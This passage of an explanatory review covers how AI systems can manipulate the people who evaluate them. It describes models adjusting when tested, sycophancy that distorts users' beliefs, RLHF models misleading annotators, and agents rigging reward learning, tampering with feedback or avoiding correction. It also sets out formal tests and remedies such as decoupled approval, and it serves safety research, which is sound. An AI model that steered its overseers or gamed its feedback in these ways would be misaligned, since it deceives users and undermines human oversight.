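*Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano also said in the lectures that AI systems can detect when someone is testing them, and already adjust their behaviour to what the evaluator seems to be looking for. Like flattery, this can earn a better grade without changing the evaluator's standards.

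### Changing what people believe or want

Conversational AI can persuade people when someone asks it to. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Further training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changes to their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Using a larger model or tailoring the argument to the individual mattered less, which is somewhat reassuring for anyone who worries mainly about models exploiting intimate knowledge of their users.

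Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Some of these models were trained explicitly to persuade, so their influence was intended. If winning approval ever came to depend on persuading people, the same kind of training could presumably make models more persuasive and less accurate.

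*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI with that of ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The AI was more persuasive than the experts. Earlier systems had been no more persuasive than people on average, so older results give an overseer little reassurance about newer systems.

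A model that can persuade people on request may not do so unprompted. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separates the two by measuring both how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how much it changes people's beliefs and behaviour. Its experiments cover public policy, finance and health, with participants in the United States, Britain and India.

Sycophancy can influence people even though it starts from what they already think. Cheng and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

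After the live conversations, users of the approving chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than users of the disapproving one, and were 10% less willing to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour. The differences were larger for the imagined conflicts, at 43 to 62% for being in the right and 21 to 28% for willingness to make amends. Neither friendly wording nor telling readers that a human had written the reply changed these effects.

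These experiments had no neutral condition. One would be hard to create, since Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from the disapproving chatbot persuading people that they had behaved badly. That effect might even be welcome in the imagined conflicts, where the forum's community had judged the person to be in the wrong. Either way, a short exchange changed how people judged their own conduct, and the direction depended on whether the researchers had told the AI to approve or disapprove.

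*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains how an AI's agreement could strengthen a person's belief without the AI saying anything false. Suppose someone has a hypothesis h\* and asks an AI for examples. An impartial source would draw its data d from p(d | true process). A sycophantic AI draws them from p(d | h\*), the examples to be expected if the person were right. Someone who takes these for a fair sample will reasonably become more confident, but will get no closer to the truth.

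The paper tested this with a task in which people tried to find the rule behind sets of numbers. Among the 105 people who used a GPT model with its default behaviour, confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points between the first and third rounds. The effect was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and individual changes varied widely.

The results of Naveed and Fain's study are more mixed. People changed their opinion ratings about as often with the strongly sycophantic version of the AI as with the objective one. The clearest difference was in confidence, which fell in 14% of discussions with the objective version but only 4% with the version given no special instructions. Opinions also became stronger less often with the objective version. This fits the idea that agreeable models mostly protect the views people arrive with. But everyone talked to some version of the AI, so the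 study can't separate the AI's influence from the effect of spending time thinking about a question.

Sharma and colleagues used language models to classify 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. About one conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion. About one in 2,000 showed signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief. Both rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, the first would amount to about 76,000 cases.

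The most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, while fabrication was rare. Users typically brought a suspicion or a grand idea about themselves, Claude confirmed it, and they built on the confirmation. By the end, some held elaborate beliefs about conspiracies against them. Each reply may have flattered a view the person already had, but that view changed over the whole conversation. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation in isolation and had no comparison group, so they could not establish how far Claude had caused the change. The data also don't show that training had rewarded Claude for changing users' beliefs, because the conversations would look the same if the change were a side effect of a general tendency to agree.

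Most of this evidence concerns people's beliefs and confidence, and less of it concerns what they want. The closest evidence on wants is the weaker intentions to apologise in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Sharma and colleagues also looked for users who had adopted value judgments at odds with their own values, and detected none in the 1.5 million conversations. They warn that such a change would be hard to see in a single transcript, particularly if the person never noticed it.

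### Whether changed people give higher ratings

Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the approving replies. They rated these replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted their source more, and in the live conversations were 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again. The same replies had made them surer that they were in the right, but that change may not have caused the higher ratings. People may simply enjoy agreement, and could have given the same ratings if their opinion of the conflict had not changed.

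Another of their results suggests that lower approval does not always mean less influence. When readers believed that an AI rather than a person had written the reply, they trusted it less and rated it lower, but it affected their judgment of the conflict just as much.

Naveed and Fain also found that the objective version changed people's opinions about as often as the version without special instructions, even though its average satisfaction rating was lower (3.76 versus 4.41 on a five-point scale). The lower ratings may partly reflect tone, since the instructions affected the model's manner as well as its willingness to disagree. The sycophantic versions earned no higher ratings than the version without instructions, so more flattery may stop raising ratings once a model is agreeable enough, at least in short conversations.

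The closest evidence from real use comes from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that some Claude users leave. Sharma and colleagues sampled more than 500,000 rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025. The share of thumbs-up was above average in interactions with a moderate or severe potential for distortion, and in those where the user seemed to have actually adopted a false belief. It was well below average when users had acted against their own values or accepted judgments that were not really theirs, partly because the method used regret as one of the signs of such cases.

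One would expect this pattern if people kept approving of an influence they hadn't noticed, but it is only a correlation. People who are easily drawn into a false belief may also be generous with their ratings, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more sceptical reply. The ratings also cover whole conversations, so they don't show which part the user liked.

There is more direct evidence that trained systems can change one narrow kind of belief, which is what annotators think of the answer they are rating. Wen and co-authors (2024), whose work Williams and colleagues discuss, found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead annotators into approving wrong answers to factual and coding questions. Believing that an answer is correct is an obvious reason to rate it highly. It is much less clear that people will reward a system that has changed their politics,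 tastes or view of their own health.

To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to conversations that do or don't shift their views, wait until the pleasure of the conversation has worn off, and then have everyone rate the same new set of answers. Alice's case would need an even longer study, because her assistant's soothing worked over months, whereas Cheng and colleagues, and Naveed and Fain, collected their ratings within a single session.

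## Formal tests for whether an agent can steer its own evaluation

Before building a system or recruiting anyone for an experiment, a designer can check whether the training set-up gives the AI a reason to change its judges. The DR-MDP definition of an influence incentive tests whether every optimal policy changes the person. A second formalism tests whether the agent's behaviour affects which reward function it ends up with, and a third tests whether the agent's action can affect its score through the person. The three tests can give different results for the same agent.

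### Learning a reward function while maximising it

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn their reward function while already maximising it. If human feedback determines that function, such an agent may gain by steering the feedback. They mention an algorithm that is rewarded when a user correctly enters a secret password. It has a reason to tell the user the password while nominally asking for it.

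In their model, the agent takes n actions and receives an observation after each one. A complete history h is the full record, a₁o₁a₂o₂…aₙoₙ. A reward function R gives a number to each complete history. A *reward-learning process*, ρ, is a rule that says how probable each reward function is, given what happened:

P(R | h, ρ)

This definition is broad enough to cover both careful inference from years of conversation and a rule such as "adopt whatever the user said last".

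The agent acts in an environment μ, which determines how probable each observation is. It doesn't know which environment it is in, but it starts with a prior over the possibilities and updates on what it sees. Write P(μ | h) for its updated probabilities. A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if there is some rule η that assigns probabilities to reward functions from the environment alone, such that for every R and every h

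P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h)

In other words, the world determines which reward function is correct, and the history matters only as evidence about the world. The agent's actions can affect how much it learns about the correct reward function, but can't change which one is correct.

A weaker condition looks only at averages. After a history h, the average of the reward functions the process might settle on, weighted by their probabilities, is

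e_ρ(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R

An equal mixture of a function that pays 10 and one that pays 1, for example, pays 5.5. The process is *unriggable* if, starting from any partial history h′, the expected value of this average,

Σ_h P(h | h′, π) · e_ρ(h)

is the same for every policy π. Otherwise the process is *riggable*.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent that updates correctly on evidence cannot expect its beliefs to move in a direction it chooses. An investigator can decide which witness to interview, but if they expect the interview to raise their confidence in someone's guilt, they should already be more confident. Some unriggable processes are still influenceable, as the paper's main example shows.

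### The banker and the doctor

A child will ask one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. If the parent answers "banker", the child will adopt the reward function R_B, and if the parent answers "doctor", the child will adopt R_D. Banking is the easier career to do well in, so the child receives a reward of 10 under R_B and 1 under R_D, whichever parent the child asked. The properties of this learning process depend on what the child believes about the parents, even though the process itself stays the same.

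If the child thinks the parents agree and are equally likely to favour banking or medicine, the process is uninfluenceable. The rule η assigns R_B to the world in which both parents say "banker" and R_D to the world in which both say "doctor". The child can find out which world it is in by asking either parent.

Suppose the child thinks that each parent's answer is an independent coin flip, so that all four combinations have probability ¼. Whichever parent the child asks, the expected reward function is ½R_B + ½R_D, so the process is unriggable, but it is not uninfluenceable. Consider the world in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother makes R_B certain and leaves this world possible, so η would have to assign R_B to it. By the same reasoning, asking the father means η would have to assign R_D to it, and no η can do both. In this world, the right career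 depends on whom the child asks, although the child cannot exploit this without knowing what each parent would say.

Finally, suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The expected reward function is R_B after asking the mother and R_D after asking the father, so the process is riggable. The child asks the mother and gets a reward of 10. Armstrong and colleagues say this is not really learning, because the child chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask.

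The last case differs from the one before it only in that the child knows more. The definition of unriggable must hold from every partial history, so the process is already riggable if the child could first find out which way each parent leans and then choose whom to ask. An AI assistant that gradually learns which wording gets which verdict from its user is in much the same position.

Bob's case under final reward, with a single step, has the same structure as the child's riggable case, since the AI's action determines which version of Bob supplies the reward function. If the AI exposes him to conspiracy theories, the influenced Bob supplies the function and the AI earns 100. If it leaves him alone, the natural Bob supplies the function and the AI earns 10.

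### Inverting a reward and sacrificing one

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another of the paper's examples, an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss will decide whether it plays White or Black. Normally it receives a reward of 1 if its side wins. But before the toss, the agent can take an action that swaps the two possible reward functions without swapping the sides. If it does this and the coin gives it White, it is rewarded when Black wins.

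Losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one, so the agent swaps the reward functions and then loses. The process is still unriggable, because with or without the swap the agent has a 50% chance of ending up with the function that rewards a White win and a 50% chance of ending up with the one that rewards a Black win. The test misses the harm because it averages over the coin toss, while the harm depends on how the reward function is paired with the side the agent is playing.

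A riggable process can lead to stranger results. In a modified version of the banker and doctor example, asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 point under both reward functions, and the child still knows what each parent will say.

| Action | Value under R_B | Value under R_D | Function the child adopts | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | R_B | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | R_D | 1 |

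Asking the mother is worse by 1 point whichever career is right. The child asks her anyway because doing so brings a reward of 9 instead of 1. Armstrong and colleagues say an agent is *sacrificing reward with certainty* when it picks a policy even though another would do better under every reward function the process could settle on.

An overseer who doesn't know what they want could reasonably accept an agent that gambles on one answer, but it is hard to think of a reason to accept an agent that picks an option that is worse whichever answer is right. The example is therefore a stronger objection to riggable learning than the mere fact that the agent affects what it learns.

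### What the two theorems establish

A *relabelling* replaces each reward function with another while preserving averages, so that a 50–50 mixture of two functions becomes a 50–50 mixture of their replacements. Under Theorem 7 of the paper, a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions gives it an optimal policy that sacrifices reward with certainty. Subtracting a point for asking the mother is one such relabelling.

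To see why riggability allows this, take a riggable process. There must be some point at which two actions, a and b, lead to different expected reward functions. Relabel the functions so that each of them pays exactly 1 less after a than after b, and pays 0 after anything else. This still leaves room to make the function expected after a pay well and the one expected after b pay badly:

| Expected reward function | Pays after a | Pays after b |
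|---|---|---|
| The one that a leads to | 1 | 2 |
| The one that b leads to | −1 | 0 |

An agent receives 1 for choosing a and 0 for choosing b. The best policy therefore chooses a, although every function rates a lower than b.

An unriggable process never has this problem. Suppose that one policy were certain to beat another under every reward function. Then for each function there would be a threshold below everything the better policy might earn and above everything the worse policy might earn. Because the process is unriggable, both policies have the same expected reward function, and so the same average threshold. The better policy's value is above this average and the worse policy's is below it, so the worse policy cannot be optimal. The result holds under any relabelling, because relabelling doesn't make an unriggable process riggable.

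Whether a riggable process makes an agent sacrifice reward depends on the actual reward values. In the original banker example, the child loses no reward by asking the mother. But by the theorem, the structure of a riggable process never rules out such a sacrifice, and a designer who trains an AI on human feedback usually has little idea what the reward values will be.

Theorem 4 shows that for any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, defined on a possibly larger set of environments, with the same expected reward function after every complete history. The new set of environments also gives the same probabilities for what the agent will observe. Since only the expected reward function matters for the agent's choices, the two processes have the same optimal policies.

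The case in which the parents' answers are independent shows how this works. No rule could assign R_B or R_D to each world, but a rule that uses mixtures can do it:

- Both parents say "banker": 1½R_B − ½R_D
- The parents disagree: ½R_B + ½R_D
- Both parents say "doctor": 1½R_D − ½R_B

If the mother says "banker", the child gives probability ½ to the world in which both parents say it and ½ to the world in which they disagree. The average of the corresponding functions is R_B, as the original process required. The unusual coefficients come from starting at ½R_B + ½R_D, then adding ½R_B − ½R_D for each "banker" answer and subtracting it for each "doctor" answer. The answer the child never hears is equally likely to add or subtract this term, so it cancels out on average.

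The general proof builds its rule in the same way, one step at a time. This is possible because a complete specification of the environment determines how the world would respond to every possible sequence of actions, including those the agent never takes. There are usually many more such environments than histories, which leaves plenty of freedom to choose a rule that fits. Unriggability guarantees that the contributions from actions not taken cancel.

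This result shows that an uninfluenceable process can still lead to bad behavior. The chess agent's process is unriggable, so some uninfluenceable process has the same optimal policies, including the one that swaps the reward functions and then loses. That process counts as uninfluenceable because, under it, strange mixtures of the two reward functions are facts about the world. An overseer therefore needs η to assign the right reward function to each world, which the formal condition does not ensure.

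An uninfluenceable process also doesn't limit how the agent learns. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent trying to learn more about a person's preferences might forcefully interrogate them.

Preventing rigging also has a practical drawback. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. If Alice can change her assistant's goals by complaining, the assistant can change them too by influencing whether she complains. To prevent this, developers would have to decide in advance what counts as evidence about her wishes, and if they could do that well, they would have much less need for her corrections. Armstrong and colleagues also give a general method for making any learning process uninfluenceable, which replaces what the agent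 learns with what it would have learned under a fixed default policy. They test the method in small gridworlds.

### Drawing the route from an action to a score

Riggability concerns the reward function the agent ends up with, and checking it requires the agent's prior and all the relevant probabilities. A *causal influence diagram* is a graph of which variables can affect which others, so drawing one doesn't require any probabilities. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the scores it maximises, and circles for everything else. An arrow into a circle or diamond means the variable at the arrow's start can affect the one at its end. An arrow into a square means the agent knows the variable at the arrow's start when it decides.

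Consider an assistant whose answers a user rates. The diagram could have a square for the answer, a diamond for the rating, and three circles, for the user's earlier preferences, the user's later preferences and the usefulness of the answer. Its arrows would be:

- earlier preferences → answer, if the assistant knows something about the user
- earlier preferences → later preferences
- answer → usefulness → rating
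- answer → later preferences → rating

The developer wants the assistant to earn its rating by being useful. But the last line gives another route to a high rating, through the user.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a precise meaning to the idea that an agent has a reason to use such a route. Let D be the decision, U the total score and X some other variable. Write X_d for the value that X would have taken if the decision had been d. Then U_{X_d} is the score the agent would get if X took that value while the actual decision still had all its other effects. There is an *instrumental control incentive* on X if, for every optimal policy,

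E[U_{X_d} | what the agent knows] ≠ E[U | what the agent knows]

for some alternative decision d. The question is whether it would matter to the score if the agent could choose its effect on X separately from its other effects.

Under final reward with one step, the best action is to expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which he then scores at +100. If he were still exposed but had the mind he would have had if the AI had left him alone, he would score the exposure at −100. This change in score means there is an instrumental control incentive on Bob's later cognitive state. Under real-time reward with one step, Bob scores the action with his earlier mind, so changing his later cognitive state doesn't affect the score and there is no such incentive.

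The definition of an instrumental control incentive requires both that X matters to the score and that the agent can affect X. The assistant in the diagram would probably benefit if its user had started out with easily satisfied preferences, so those earlier preferences have what Everitt, Carey and colleagues call *value of control*. But no arrow leads from the answer to those preferences, so the assistant has no instrumental control incentive on them.

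The graph alone is often enough to rule out an incentive, but Everitt, Hutter and colleagues point out that it can never establish the presence of an instrumental goal. For a single decision, Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that a diagram *admits* an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when it contains a directed path from D to U through X. If there is no such path, either the decision cannot change X or X cannot change the score, so substituting X_d for X has no effect. If there is a path, some choice of numbers for the diagram produces an incentive, but the numbers in the actual case may not. For example, a rating might ignore the user's preferences even though the diagram allows it to depend on them.

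This is still useful for design. *Agent Incentives* discusses a recommender system that chooses posts to maximise clicks. Posts affect users' opinions, which affect clicks, so there is a path from posts to clicks through the user's opinions. The recommender might, for example, stir up strong emotions because an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict. The paper suggests rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the original user. This removes the path through the user's changed opinions, provided that the model accurately predicts the original user's clicks and doesn't reflect the effects of earlier posts.

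Everitt, Carey and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limits. It cannot compare the strength of two incentives, because the graph has no numbers. The designer must know the causal relationships, though many of them follow from how the designer built the system. Diagrams are also poorly suited to relationships that change over time. The theorem covers only one decision, but that decision can be the choice of an entire policy, and one would apply it to a long conversation this way.

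### Feedback tampering

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues use the same diagrams for agents whose reward function can change while they act. They distinguish the *intended* reward function, which captures the task the user has in mind, from the *implemented* one, which produces the rewards the agent receives. At time t, these rewards are

R_t = R(S_t; Θ_t)

where S_t is the state of the world and Θ_t specifies the reward function currently in use. The agent can raise its reward by way of S_t, which normally means doing the task, or by way of Θ_t. *Feedback tampering* is their name for inappropriately influencing how people's feedback trains or updates the implemented function. It differs from breaking into the computer and rewriting the reward program, since the agent works through the channel that people use to correct it.

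Their example is a small grid containing rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds moved to a goal area, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function so that diamonds earn +1 and rocks −1. The grid also has two squares that flip these values when the agent steps on them. An ordinary reward-maximising agent sets both values to +1 and collects everything.

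This counts as tampering because it breaks conditions supplied by the designer. Here, the agent must not walk around the user to avoid correction and must not step on the two squares. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues say that tampering cannot be identified in a standard MDP, because nothing in the mathematics marks part of the environment as a reward function or defines which changes to it are acceptable.

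Armstrong and colleagues describe riggability as akin to an incentive for feedback tampering, and the two often coincide. But riggability doesn't depend on a list of acceptable changes. In the grid, visiting the user changes the reward function from rocks to diamonds, while avoiding the user leaves it unchanged. The process is riggable because the expected result depends on the agent's policy, even though the designer hoped the agent would visit the user.

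With a human overseer, the designer would have to specify in the conditions which ways of affecting the person's feedback are acceptable. These would presumably include giving Alice accurate information about her health, but not soothing her until she stopped asking. The designer has to supply this distinction because the formalism takes it as an input and cannot produce it.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues discuss one remedy, in which the agent treats feedback as evidence about a hidden, fixed reward function. Under their assumptions, the agent's only reason to influence the feedback is then to make it more informative. But the designer has to specify how feedback relates to the hidden function, because the agent never observes that function and so cannot learn the relationship from data. Designers often assume that people act roughly rationally in pursuit of what they want, but this may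 not hold for feedback that the agent has tampered with. An assistant that relied on this assumption could take Alice's contentment after months of soothing as evidence of what she had wanted all along.

### Where the tests disagree

The DR-MDP definition doesn't depend on why the person changed. Carroll and colleagues describe it as broader than definitions that use causal diagrams, mainly because it includes side effects. The three tests also differ in other ways, as applying them to some of the examples shows. For Bob, the learning process in the table is whatever determines how he evaluates each step.

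| Case | Learning process | Instrumental control incentive | DR-MDP influence incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob, final reward, one step | Riggable | Yes | Yes |
| Bob, real-time reward, one step | Uninfluenceable | No | No |
| Bob, real-time reward, two steps | Riggable | Yes | No |
| Chess agent that can swap its reward functions | Unriggable but influenceable | Yes | No |
| Agent rewarded only for acting randomly, when random actions change a person | Uninfluenceable | No | Yes |

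With real-time reward and two steps, the AI's best plan is to leave Bob alone twice, which earns 20. Under the DR-MDP definition, there is therefore no influence incentive. But suppose the AI left Bob alone at the first step, and at the second he had the cognitive state that exposure would have given him. He would then rate being left alone −100 instead of 10, making the total −90. Because his cognitive state affects the score and the AI can affect that state, there is an instrumental control incentive, even though the AI does best by not using its influence. The process is also riggable, because some policy would change how Bob evaluates the second step. That policy doesn't have to be worth following, though it would be with a third step.

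The DR-MDP definition fails to catch the chess agent for the same reason the riggability test does. The two reward functions can be modeled as cognitive states of a person who wants either White or Black to win. The definition compares how likely each sequence of cognitive states is with and without the AI's intervention. Both states have probability ½ either way, so it detects no influence. The causal test does detect the swap, because if the agent still lost on purpose but had the reward function it would have had without the swap, it would earn 0 instead of 1.

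If the agent that acts randomly influences the person, that is a side effect, because the influence doesn't affect its score. Everitt, Carey and colleagues deliberately exclude such effects. Carroll and colleagues say that people who exclude them generally assume that accidental effects are milder than those an agent has a reason to produce. Farquhar and colleagues (2022) made this assumption precise, calling it "stability", but their own simulated recommender system appeared to violate it. Carroll and colleagues cite that apparent violation as their reason for preferring a broader definition.

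Their argument is convincing if the question is what will happen to the person, since an AI that changes someone's opinions by accident has still changed them. The narrower definition is better for finding the cause, because a designer can use it to identify which route to the score to remove, though removing a route doesn't prevent a side effect. The broader definition also depends on a do-nothing baseline, which a causal diagram doesn't need.

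The tests also depend on how the designer describes the problem. Armstrong and colleagues point out that any learning process can be folded into one fixed reward function over histories:

R^ρ(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R(h)

When the child knows what the parents will say, this function gives a reward of 10 for asking the mother and 1 for asking the father. An agent that maximises it behaves exactly like the child but has nothing to rig, because its reward function never changes. Someone who saw only this function could not tell whether the process behind it was riggable. The child's choice looks like rigging because we see the parents' answers as advice about which career is right.

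### Influence, incentive and intention

Under the DR-MDP definition, whether an AI has an incentive to influence someone depends only on optimal policies, so an AI can influence people without an incentive to do so. For example, a badly trained chatbot might upset its users even though the best policy for its objective would have left them calm. A weak chatbot trained on an objective like final reward might instead have an incentive to persuade people but never discover how.

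Carroll and colleagues also call a person's reward "uninfluenceable" if it evolves the same way under every policy as it would if the assistant did nothing. Armstrong and colleagues apply the word to a learning process, which can be uninfluenceable even when the person's reward is not. For example, a process that relies only on what Alice wrote down last year is uninfluenceable in this sense, however much the assistant can change Alice herself.

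None of this shows whether an agent intends to influence anyone. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention by an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, whereas an instrumental control incentive concerns optimal policies and whether control over a variable would help or harm their score. The paper proves that the two still share graphical criteria: an agent can intentionally bring about an outcome only if the outcome lies on a path from its decision to its utility. In the diagram, removing the path through the user therefore rules out intentional manipulation for the sake of the score, but a trained system may have goals that the designer's diagram doesn't contain.

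### Recent extensions

Researchers continue to apply causal influence diagrams to new problems. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses them to formalise the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) builds on versions of the diagrams that add explicit functions and several agents. These versions could represent the overseer as a decision-maker too.

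*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes adding incentives to a running agent and measuring whether its behaviour changes. It calls causal incentive analysis descriptive, since that method starts from a given graph and works out what the agent has an incentive to do. An incentive that never enters the agent's decision problem doesn't affect its behaviour, however anyone describes it. Similarly, a diagram can show a path for manipulating the overseer, but not whether a particular chatbot has learned to use it.

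The extension most relevant to changing an overseer is *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It trains an agent to consider only the current step, and relies on an overseer's approval of that step to account for the longer term. The paper uses the path criterion to compare this agent with an ordinary reinforcement learner. When choosing an action, the ordinary agent has a control incentive on every later state and reward, while the MONA agent has one only on the next state and on the reward and approval for that step.

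This removes the agent's reason to spend several steps winning over a judge to get higher ratings later. But the agent still has an incentive to control the approval it gets for the current step. Whether it can do so by changing the overseer depends on when the overseer judges the action and whether the action has had a chance to affect them by then.

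## Judging actions before their effects on the judge

An action can't change a judgment made before it happened, so one way to repair a definition of alignment based on approval is to have the overseer judge each action in advance. Bob would reject the conspiracy theories before seeing any, and Alice would presumably have rejected months of soothing if her assistant had proposed it at the start.

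### The approval-directed agent

Christiano proposed an agent of this kind in 2014. Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, a copy of his essay on a website for technical explanations, describes an AI called Arthur and an overseer called Hugh. Arthur chooses what to do in three steps:

1. It considers each action open to it.
2. It estimates how Hugh would rate that action, on a scale from 0 to 1, if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think.
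3. It takes the action with the highest expected rating.

Hugh doesn't usually rate anything, because Arthur acts on predictions of Hugh's ratings. This lets one Hugh oversee many agents, and the agents can predict how he would rate an action if he had more time, computers and assistants than he could actually spare. Christiano prefers to imagine Hugh thinking for a few hours rather than a few years, partly because very long reflection might change Hugh's priorities.

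A goal-directed agent would instead look for the action that best achieves some outcome. If its designers got the goal slightly wrong, it would have a reason to hide the mistake from them. Christiano expects Arthur to fail less badly. If Hugh felt apathetic and rated actions carelessly, Arthur would do careless work, and Hugh would probably notice.

Hugh still has to choose his ratings carefully. Suppose Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Hugh could avoid this by rating actions on what Arthur knew at the time, or by penalising unnecessary caution only slightly. For example, if he gave an unnecessary detour 0.995, the expected rating of taking the detour would be just above 0.995,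 and Arthur would take it.

### Why Arthur makes no effort to manipulate Hugh

In one version of the proposal, Hugh can rate any action at any time, including long after Arthur has acted, and Arthur learns from these examples to predict his ratings. Arthur then takes whichever action available now has the highest predicted rating. An agent that maximised the total of all future ratings would have a reason to influence Hugh, but Arthur does not maximise that total, and Christiano concludes that it "will make no effort to manipulate these judgments".

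He cautions in brackets that the predictions depend on what Arthur expects itself to do, because Arthur's behaviour affects what Hugh says later. Bob's numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose Bob is the overseer and enters his ratings after the action has affected him.

| What Arthur expects to do | Predicted rating for exposing Bob | Predicted rating for leaving him alone | What Arthur then does |
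|---|---|---|---|
| Leave Bob alone | −100 | 10 | Leaves him alone |
| Expose Bob | 100 | −100 | Exposes him |

Either expectation confirms itself. If Arthur expects to expose Bob, it predicts the ratings Bob would give as a conspiracy theorist, and those ratings favour exposure. Arthur isn't trying to change Bob in either case, but it can still end up doing so, and the rule for choosing actions doesn't determine which expectation it starts with. The second row disappears if Arthur has to predict what Bob would say before any exposure. So preventing manipulation depends on when Bob's judgment is taken, as well as on Arthur having no interest in manipulating people.

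### Foresight, hindsight and decoupled feedback

*Foresight evaluation* means judging an action before anyone carries it out. *Hindsight evaluation* means judging it after its effects have occurred, including its effects on the judge. *Decoupled feedback* is an evaluation from someone whom the action or outcome has not affected.

Foresight evaluations are decoupled automatically, since the action being judged has had no effects yet. Feedback given after the assistant acts can also be decoupled if it concerns an action the assistant didn't take. For example, Alice's assistant can give her a frank answer about her diet, then ask how she would have rated a soothing one. Her rating can't have been influenced by the soothing answer because she never received it.

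Judgments made in hindsight can be better informed, as with the piano lessons. Liang and co-authors (2025) proposed using hindsight to reduce sycophancy, by showing evaluators a simulation of what an AI's answer would lead to. *MONA* argues that for future superhuman systems it will be safer to collect feedback before evaluators see an action's consequences, and to deal with sycophancy by other means.

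A person can judge actions in advance without guessing at their consequences. One system learns to predict what would follow from each action, and the person chooses among the predicted futures before any of them happens. Christiano and co-authors used this combination in a 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The predictor learns from the outcomes of past actions, but today's overseer judges the predictions. That overseer would reject an advertisement predicted to leave its viewers happily obsessed with paperclips, although the viewers would approve of it afterward.

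### Hindsight creep

The paperclip future is easy to judge because it is obviously strange. Jonathan Uesato's *Importance of foresight evaluations within ELK*, a response to the 2021 report, focuses on futures that are much harder to judge. They might contain unfamiliar technologies, ideologies and social norms. An evaluator might see that people there were happy but be unable to tell whether life had gone well for them or an AI had manipulated them into liking it.

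Ranking the futures by how happy their inhabitants seem lets people who may have been manipulated make the decision, which reintroduces the incentive that judging in advance was supposed to remove. Uesato calls this *hindsight creep*. The procedure still looks like foresight because someone signs off before the AI acts, but the evaluator is only repeating the judgment of people in those futures.

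The design of the predictor can cause the same problem. If it shows the evaluator only the reports that people in the future would write about their situation, the evaluator couldn't tell whether the AI had manipulated those people into writing glowing ones. Predicted camera footage is better, but it doesn't help much if the evaluator only uses it to watch people filling in satisfaction surveys. In Alice's case, a forecast that she will be content with her diet in six months would be accurate, and she might well approve the plan because of it. A forecast of what she will be eating would be more useful.

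Asking people in one future to judge another would keep the feedback decoupled, but the world they were judging might be just as unfamiliar to them. The more direct remedy is to help evaluators understand what they are judging, perhaps with AI assistance, although the assistant could then influence them too.

The problem's severity depends on how far ahead overseers have to look. People already decide what to do tomorrow and trust their future selves to decide about the day after. If overseers only had to look that far ahead, they would seldom have to judge a future they couldn't understand. This seems plausible for a diet plan, but less so for decisions that quickly transform a society.

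### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, start from a problem like Alice's, in which an assistant trained on its user's satisfaction changes the user. Asking the user to approve every action before the agent takes it would avoid this, but they consider this impractical. They propose *decoupled approval* instead. At each step, the agent's policy independently draws two actions, a and k. The agent carries out a and asks for feedback on k. Training then makes k more or less likely according to the feedback.

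Their theory assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the feedback whatever the agent asks about. If δ(s, k) is the true approval for k in state s, the agent observes

δ(s, k) + c(s′)

where c(s′) is the distortion in the state that follows action a. Suppose an agent is equally likely to work or to tamper, that the true approval is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, and that tampering adds 10 to any feedback.

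| | Average feedback on working | Average feedback on tampering |
|---|---|---|
| No distortion | 1 | 0 |
| Agent asks about the action it took | 1 | 10 |
| Decoupled approval | 6 | 5 |

With decoupled approval, half of the feedback on each action arrives after the agent has tampered, so each action's average rises by 5 points and working keeps its true lead of 1 point. Uesato and colleagues prove more generally that each update in policy-gradient training, a standard method that shifts a policy towards actions with better feedback, is on average the same as it would have been without tampering.

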